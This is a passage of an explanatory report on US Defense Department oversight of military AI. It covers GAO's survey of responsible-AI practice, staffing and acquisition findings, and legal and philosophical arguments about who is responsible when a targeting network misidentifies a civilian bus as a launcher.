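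Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after it was fielded, and seven said someone would. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some projects were at an early stage, so perhaps nobody had decided yet. But monitoring is important because operators may not notice when a system starts to miss targets. Suppose a recogniser finds 19 of the 20 missile launchers in an area, and the enemy then covers them with a new kind of netting. If the recogniser now finds only 14, its operators see five fewer alerts and may conclude that five launchers have left.

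The answers on formal oversight were better. Nine of the ten organisations had set up, or begun to set up, oversight bodies in their guidance, and seven had taken steps to define oversight activities. So at least two had set up a body, or begun to, but had not started to define what it would do.

Press accounts give nearly all the answers as totals and link only a few remarks to a service. According to Bot Mutiny, an Air Force respondent complained that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. A Marine Corps respondent said that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much targeting work takes place. These remarks identify real obstacles but are not enough to rank the services. Even a full breakdown would cover only one project per service, and an answer about one Army project would be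 weak evidence about the Army's others.

### The six tenets

The tenets come from a memo that Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks signed in May 2021, which the Department of Defense's *Memo Outlines DOD Plans for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* announced. They apply the five ethical principles of 2020 in six areas:

- governance: structures and processes for oversight and accountability, in each organisation and across the department;
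- warfighter trust: training for users, and testing that includes real-time monitoring, measures of the software's confidence and feedback from users;
- product and acquisition lifecycle: tools and guidance for managing risk from a system's design onwards;
- requirements validation: building responsible AI into the formal requirements for a system;
- responsible AI ecosystem: cooperation with allies, universities and industry, partly to promote shared norms;
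- AI workforce: recruiting, training and keeping people who understand responsible AI.

The 2022 Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway broke the tenets into 64 "lines of effort" and assigned each to an office. Its governance goal included giving users and developers clear ways to report concerns, according to the copy on StratML, a website that republishes agencies' plans.

The tenets have less force than Directive 3000.09 or the testing manual. Czyz told NPR that the document is a memo and "not a department instruction", though she said people building AI at the Pentagon understood the tenets to be important. A project manager who neglects them may break no formal rule, unless the same duty appears elsewhere. The four answers on requirements therefore matter more, because writing a tenet into a system's requirements is one way to bind a supplier to it.

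The meaning of "responsible AI" has also changed since the survey. GAO notes that the January 2026 AI strategy "clarified" that the term means using models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. This definition concerns what a supplier may forbid, not whether a system works or anyone monitors it. The strategy also required the CDAO to bring existing AI policy into line with its directions. If GAO repeats the survey, a project could count as aligned for reasons not in the 2021 memo.

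### How far the ten answers can be generalised

GAO calls the sample nongeneralizable, meaning it can't be used to estimate figures for the whole department. GAO did not choose the ten projects at random, and even a random sample of ten would be too small for a precise estimate. If three of ten randomly chosen officials did not know whether monitoring would continue, the true share across the department could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%. The sample also gives the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which counters weapons of mass destruction, as much weight as the Army.

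Four years after the memo, four projects in the sample had not built the tenets into their requirements. The sample is small, but these four are enough to show that not every Pentagon AI project includes them.

The dates also limit the findings. Officials answered between 12 June and 14 August 2025, months before the strategy in which Hegseth told the department to move faster. GAO updated its descriptions of the projects until March 2026, but the officials' answers predate the strategy, so they can serve as a baseline but cannot show whether it weakened oversight.

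The officials were also describing their own projects. Seven of them said that monitoring would continue, but this was a plan, and a survey cannot establish whether anyone later looks at the data. The survey also did not measure accuracy. A mine recogniser could have an oversight body, a monitoring plan and perfectly aligned requirements and still miss a third of the mines, and a more accurate one might have hardly any paperwork. Comparing their accuracy requires trials with known answers, and the Pentagon office that oversees such trials has been told to cut its staff by half.

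GAO is good at checking whether offices have staff, committees meet, and records and contracts exist. These facts are weaker evidence about a weapon than a test result, but they are much easier to publish because a list of vacant posts, for example, is of no use to an enemy.

### Three people in ten posts

The CDAO's Responsible AI Division is supposed to build trust in AI by assessing, testing and monitoring it, and to simplify the rules. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for this work, including an AI ethicist. By February 2026, three were filled. CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others while the office was restructuring after it moved under the research and engineering chief.

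These three share the work with others. The Pathway assigns the CDAO to write guidance and the individual military organisations to carry it out, each with its own Responsible AI lead. Two other CDAO branches also have a role, and one of them compares AI projects with existing policy to find gaps. The shortage therefore means that a project team with a question about the guidance has few people to ask, not that three people review 378 systems. Officials told GAO that better access to expertise would help them.

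The main forum for such questions, the Responsible AI Working Council, founded in 2021, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials said other work, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Four organisations told GAO that collaboration could have eased problems they had in those months. Bot Mutiny reports that Air Force officials, for example, had trouble finding out what others did while building their own governance system. Most of the survey took place during or just after this gap, which may have made some answers worse than they would have been a year earlier.

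By April 2026, 29 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort (about 45%) were still incomplete. That share could understate or overstate how much work remains, because the lines differ in difficulty. One of the first that the department finished required each organisation to name or hire a Responsible AI lead, which is far easier than building a way to monitor fielded models.

### What the department agreed to do

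GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter setting out its members' duties and how often it meets, and that the CDAO address the division's need for staff. The department agreed to both recommendations by email. A GAO representative told NPR that the department had carried out neither by 22 October, only eight days after publication.

The department accepted the recommendation on staff, but this may not lead to much, since its own officials had said they probably would not hire. It could fill the seven posts, move the work to another branch, or decide that the division needs fewer than ten people. Only filling the posts would clearly give project teams access to more specialists.

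GAO had earlier recommended that the CDAO set a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. The Pentagon partially agreed. In August 2024 it planned to finish labelling the relevant jobs by September 2026, but said it needed more money to do everything GAO had asked. By September 2025 it had sent GAO nothing further, and the recommendation was still open in May 2026. GAO has now suggested that Congress order the department to carry out this recommendation and another about which organisations are responsible for what in AI projects, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

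In an evaluation of how the CDAO governs and buys AI, the Pentagon's inspector general counts a recommendation as "resolved" once managers agree to act or propose a suitable step, and as "closed" only after inspectors have verified the correction. When the evaluation came out in early 2025, one of its two recommendations to the CDAO was closed and the other was only resolved. By that standard, GAO's two new recommendations are at best resolved.

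### Thirteen purchases

In a separate review six months earlier, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), GAO studied 13 AI purchases by four government departments and agencies and analysed 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025. The auditors chose the four defence cases from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. The cases included Maven's image-recognition programme at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Army's Project Linchpin and an Air Force chatbot. Findings from this sample cannot be generalised either, but the auditors read the contracts and did not have to rely entirely on what officials told them.

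Every agency GAO examined had trouble with data rights. Before awarding contracts, Maven officials struggled to work out which data and intellectual property rights the government would need so that other companies could compete for the work later. They held a two-day meeting of lawyers, programme staff and contracting staff to discuss the problem and suitable contract language, but still wanted more training afterwards.

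If a contractor had owned the labels on the 150,000 images behind Maven's first models, and the government only the pictures, a new supplier would have had to label them all again, which would take 1,250 hours at 30 seconds per image. Investigators would also have needed the contractor's permission to check whether any buses had been mislabelled as launchers. Some officials running the more established programmes told GAO that the government should prioritise owning the data over acquiring the algorithm.

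Linchpin had a contract specifically for test and evaluation services, as well as licences for its infrastructure. Buying tests separately can help if the testers do not work for the company whose model they are judging. Linchpin officials also told GAO that the traditional five years of development followed by maintenance does not suit AI. GAO argues that AI needs continuing assessment because it keeps learning from new data. Networks with frozen weights do not keep learning, but they also need continuing assessment because enemies change how their equipment looks, for example by repainting launchers.

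A contract can prevent an agency from requiring later testing. In the review's clearest example, a civilian one, disaster-relief officials saved time by buying an AI planning tool through an existing contract, but its terms did not let them require the supplier to test improvements after the award. A military office that bought a targeting model the same way could face the same problem, with much more serious consequences.

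Some military purchases also fall outside the usual contracting rules. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies, using a legal arrangement meant mainly for research and prototypes. Such agreements attract companies that dislike government accounting rules and disputes over intellectual property, but GAO had previously found that they risk reducing accountability and transparency.

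The Pentagon was not systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases. Its officials told GAO that they were not ready to share any through a planned government-wide website because department policy did not require them to collect any. ExecutiveGov overstates this finding when it reports that the policies "bar" collection, and a missing requirement is easier to fix than a ban. As a result of the gap, an Army office negotiating for a vehicle recogniser may never learn what Maven's lawyers worked out in their two days. GAO recommended making collection compulsory, and the department agreed.

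### Counting the projects

The Pentagon's first inventory of its AI work, from April 2021, listed 685 projects, including at least 232 from the Army and at least 33 from the Marine Corps. It covered research and procurement but not projects paid for from operating budgets, so it could miss software that a unit had licensed. It also left out classified work, a limitation GAO discussed in a 2022 review.

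The figure of 378 reported in February 2026 counts "use cases", meaning particular situations in which someone employs AI, so it doesn't show that military AI has shrunk by almost half. One project to build a vehicle recogniser could produce three use cases if the Army put it on a drone, a tank and a helicopter. Three research projects could also end up in one tank sight and count as a single use case. EconoTimes reports that CDAO officials were still gathering information in February and thought the true total was probably higher. The classified list behind the purchasing review uses a third unit, "activities", and contains about 200 of them.

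None of these lists gives the number of neural networks. The Pentagon defines AI as machines performing tasks that normally need human intelligence, which also covers software with hand-written rules. A service could double its use of neural networks by replacing older rule-based programs, and its total number of AI projects would stay the same.

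## Arguments over who is responsible when a network errs

Auditors can check whether a project has an oversight body, but that does not establish who should be held responsible if the project's network mistakes a bus for a missile launcher. Some philosophers think it could be unfair to blame anyone.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from how people usually assign blame for what machines do. The manufacturer specifies what a machine will do, and an operator who uses it as specified accepts responsibility for the results. A person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns down a house, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. In both cases the responsible party had control, which for Matthias includes knowing the relevant facts and being free to act differently.

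Learning machines upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that uses a neural network to adapt to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. The lift also learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable.

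Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The programmers did not intend or predict the attack, and the commander did not choose the target. Together, the two papers give this argument:

1. It is fair to blame people for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
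2. A learning system can act in ways that neither its makers nor its users could foresee or control.
3. Blaming the system itself makes no sense, because punishment requires something that can suffer.
4. Such systems can therefore cause harm for which it would be unfair to blame anyone.
5. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.
6. Using weapons that typically leave nobody responsible is therefore wrong.

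The last two steps are Sparrow's. He argues that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He allows for occasional accidents.

The second premise is strongest for systems that keep learning in use. It is weaker for a recogniser with frozen weights, because testers can examine the same version that operators will use. Sparrow also accepted that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were comparable to artillery, which sometimes misses. He worried mainly about future machines that choose their own targets for their own reasons.

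But he saw a related problem even when a person makes the final decision. A fighter pilot might rely on software that marks aircraft as friend or foe, and it is unclear how far the pilot is to blame if the software is wrong. This example is much closer to Maven or ATLAS than the example of the aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers.

### Replies to the argument

The most common reply is that the commander is responsible for choosing to use the system. Sparrow objects that this would punish commanders for decisions they did not control, but they did control the decision to use the system. A commander who knows that a recogniser flags 15% of buses as launchers, and still sends it over a bus route, can easily predict that it will flag some buses, though not which ones. The reply fails if nobody told the commander about the 15%, or if the commander had no real power to refuse.

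A second reply is that weapons have always been partly unpredictable, which is true, but artillery errors follow a simpler pattern than a network's. If nearly all of a gun's shells land within 200 metres of the aim point, a commander can protect a school by aiming a kilometre away from it. A recogniser that confuses buses with launchers could send a missile wherever a bus goes. Matthias adds that an overall success rate, such as 97% of lifts running close to their best, does not determine who is responsible for a particular error. He is right, but a known error rate helps establish what risk a commander knowingly took.

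Others argue that many people share responsibility, each for their own part. Sparrow argues against blaming programmers because they may have disclosed the system's limits or been unable to predict what it would do. This could clear some programmers, but not one who hid a known fault. The weakness of sharing responsibility is that five people might each have been slightly careless, but none careless enough to punish.

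*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument altogether and holds that fully autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. Even if that is correct, investigators would still have to work out who could have prevented a particular death.

These replies make the gap much smaller, but it remains when nobody could have found the fault with reasonable care.

### Handling a network like a trained animal

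Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that soldiers who work with opaque systems should think of themselves as "handlers" rather than users. The handler of a combat dog cannot see into its mind, and the dog may disobey, but the handler learns from long experience what the dog tends to do and senses when something is wrong. Wood argues that such familiarity matters more for trust than transparency does.

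He also thinks handlers need to know how a system was trained, because training affects how it carries out a task. A Labrador trained for hunting and one trained as a guide dog will both fetch an object, but the hunting dog will charge over obstacles while the guide dog will keep its owner safe.

Handlers would need much more than a short course on the controls. They would join while developers were still training the system, study its data and mistakes, and try to trick or break it. In the field, they would decide whether conditions were safe enough to use it, and halt a strike that put civilians at too much risk. Afterwards, they would help technicians trace faults and have a say in any retraining. In return, they would answer for what the system did. A unit that downloaded a recogniser from the Army's model armory would not meet this standard, because it would have taken no part in the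 training.

Wood points out where the comparison between networks and dogs fails. One faulty network can run on many vehicles at once, and it may fail because of bad or poisoned data, while a dog may fail because of fear. Soldiers can also become too attached to machines, and Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. One of his suggestions is to pair a handler with an AI program and treat the vehicles that carry it as expendable.

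The Navy's update cycle does the reverse, since the drone stays the same and its recogniser can change every six days. Suppose a handler reviews 50 alerts a day, or 300 before the next version arrives. If a fault affects one alert in 1,000, the chance of the handler seeing it even once is:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

The handler may also not realise the alert was wrong. Teaching a dog a new command changes little else about the dog, but retraining a network can change how it treats objects unrelated to the new data.

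Handlers would carry some experience from one version to the next, such as knowing that every version so far has confused boulders with mines. The handler model could therefore work with frequent updates if handlers took part in each retraining and had time to try to fool the new version. Two days of this would take up a third of the six-day cycle. Without that time, the Navy would be blaming handlers for the errors of a network they did not know. Wood's argument is also conceptual, and he presents no trials of whether handlers' gut feelings about neural networks are reliable.

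### Judgment as a limited resource

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, first consider whether a commander should use an opaque system at all. They argue that the commander should prefer predictable software or people unless the opaque system clearly improves matters.

On one view, judgment is a resource that fatigue, stress and difficult decisions use up and that rest restores. A commander therefore has good reason to consider an opaque system if she would otherwise run out of judgment before making all her critical decisions. In one example, an enemy is massing forces. The commander can cope for now but could not handle a second front, her colleagues are equally stretched, and simpler software would not help enough. She might let an opaque system sort surveillance data, or let it handle the whole targeting process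 but only against incoming missiles and drones.

Wood and Rebera also defend intuition, because a good officer notices things that no rule or training set covers. A recogniser might correctly identify an enemy soldier who is bathing, while a person might see a reason not to kill him. Intuition is a better reason to stop an attack than to approve one. An officer who wrongly stops an attack may let a launcher escape, which can be serious. But a feeling that the label must be right adds little evidence, and acting on it could kill everyone on a bus mislabelled as a launcher.

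Part of the training commanders need is in character, including the honesty to admit their limits. They also need to know what mistakes the system might make and how serious those could be. Commanders who do not know this should not use the system, and those who know only a little should set tight limits on where and for how long it runs. Superiors should withhold the system from officers who lack the judgment to use it.

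The proposal relies on tired people to notice how tired they are, which is a practical weakness. Automation bias could also make delegating a task seem safer than it is. Wood and Rebera write that commanders who delegate to an opaque system should end the day with almost no judgment left, since otherwise they have delegated too much. Those commanders would then have almost none left for an emergency at midnight.

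Their approach works better than the handler model when a network changes every few weeks. They acknowledge that a new version may replace a model before anyone can fully review it. Under their default, unfamiliarity with a new version is a reason not to use it, so the commander could keep version 31 until someone told her how version 32 differed. This would often conflict with the Pentagon's wish to field the latest commercial models within 30 days.

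### What the law requires

The state is in principle the easiest party to hold responsible, because under international law it answers for the conduct of its armed forces whatever software they use. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) bases this on Article 4 of the international rules on state responsibility, which covers a state's organs, including the officers who authorise an attack. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have also affirmed that accountability cannot be transferred to machines, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

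Enforcing this is much harder, partly because a state can hold all the evidence and publish none of it. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar, has proposed "war torts", which would make states liable for harm done by autonomous weapons when no individual is guilty of a crime.

Command responsibility makes individual commanders liable for their forces' crimes. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, commanders can be guilty if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps. The United States has not joined the treaty. The doctrine is also hard to apply to software, because a network cannot form criminal intent, so there may be no underlying crime, and it may act too fast to warn the commander. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* therefore doubts that knowing a system's general capabilities is enough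 to show that a commander "should have known" what it would do.

American service members can also face charges under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, and the main difference between the possible offences is the state of mind that prosecutors must prove:

| Offence | State of mind |
|---|---|
| Murder | Usually intent to kill or seriously injure, or wanton disregard for life |
| Involuntary manslaughter | Culpable negligence: carelessness that disregards foreseeable harm to others |
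| Negligent homicide | Lack of due care |
| Dereliction of duty | Neglect of a duty that the person knew about or should have known about |

The three homicide offences also require the killing to be unlawful, which excludes deaths caused by a lawful attack. An honest mistake about the target is a defence to a charge that requires intent. If the charge requires only negligence, the mistake must also have been reasonable. An operator who sincerely believed that a bus was a launcher would therefore probably not be guilty of murder, but could be guilty of a lesser offence if they had ignored passengers visible on the screen.

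Victims generally cannot sue the US government for compensation for harm that arises from combat. The US Supreme Court made it somewhat easier to sue a contractor in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). In 2016, a Taliban operative who worked for the contractor Fluor at an American base in Afghanistan carried out a suicide bombing there, and an Army investigation mainly blamed Fluor's poor supervision. The court ruled six to three that an injured soldier's suit could proceed because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained about.

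Contractors still have a defence when they did what the government told them. For equipment, it comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment must have met them, and the supplier must have warned the government of any dangers that only the supplier knew about. It is unclear how this applies to a neural network, because the government might have specified a maximum false-alarm rate without anyone specifying the weights that led the network to misclassify a bus as a launcher.

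The dissenting justices warned that suits like Hencely's could draw courts into military decisions and expose sensitive documents. A suit over a targeting network might well depend on secret test results. The ruling is likely to make defence contractors reconsider how they handle risk and price their contracts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026). Congress could change the rules to make such suits easier or harder, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026).

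### A bus mistaken for a launcher

Suppose a drone's recogniser labels a bus with a long roof rack "missile launcher", an operator approves the target within 45 seconds, and a missile kills 14 passengers. Before the Army fielded this version, testers had shown it 6,000 vehicles that were not launchers, including 60 buses with roof racks. It wrongly flagged 66 of the 6,000, well within the contract's limit of 2%. But nine of those 66 were buses with roof racks:

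all vehicles = 66 / 6,000 = 1.1%

buses with roof racks = 9 / 60 = 15%

Each person's responsibility depends largely on what they knew about the second figure, or should have found out.

| Person | What they would have to have known | Records that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | That the picture showed a bus, or that roof racks confused the recogniser | Copy of the screen, approval time, training record |
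| Commander | That the recogniser often flagged such buses and that they used this road | Briefing notes, orders, intelligence on local traffic |
| Programme office | That the average hid a serious fault | Full test report, release decision, warnings sent to units |
| Tester | That such buses were common where the Army planned to use the drone | Test plan, raw results, drafts of the report |
| Supplier | That its own trials had shown the same confusion | Training labels, internal test results, messages to the Army |

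The operator was careless if the screen clearly showed windows and passengers, but most of the blame belongs to others if it showed only a label and a few grey pixels.

Suppose 20 such buses used the road each day. A commander who had seen only the 1.1% figure would expect them to cause a false alert about once every four or five days. At 15%, they would cause three a day, and it would be reckless to attack without other evidence. If the programme office received both figures and passed on only the first, the official who made that choice is probably the most to blame. The Army would have had the necessary fact but failed to get it to the person who needed it, as with the analyst's note about the school in Minab. An officer might face a charge of dereliction, while a civilian official would more likely face workplace discipline.

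The tester did a good job if the report highlighted the nine buses rather than giving only the average. The supplier would be in a strong position if it had warned the Army about roof racks and the Army had accepted the risk. If the supplier had seen the fault and did not tell the Army, the *Boyle* defence would probably fail, though the families might still struggle to obtain secret test results.

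Responsibility could shift if the network was updated after testing. Suppose testers used version 14, which never flagged these buses, but the drone carried version 15. The operator's experience and the commander's briefing would then both be based on the wrong version. The main suspect would be whoever released version 15 without repeating the tests, and investigators would need the drone's log to show which version it ran.

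Everyone may also have taken reasonable care. If version 15 flagged 3% of buses with roof racks, a test with 60 of them would have about a 16% chance of finding no errors (0.97⁶⁰ ≈ 0.16). The commander would have had a good test report, and the operator would have had an unclear picture. It might then be unfair to punish anyone, as Matthias and Sparrow feared, but the United States would still owe the families an explanation and, arguably, compensation.
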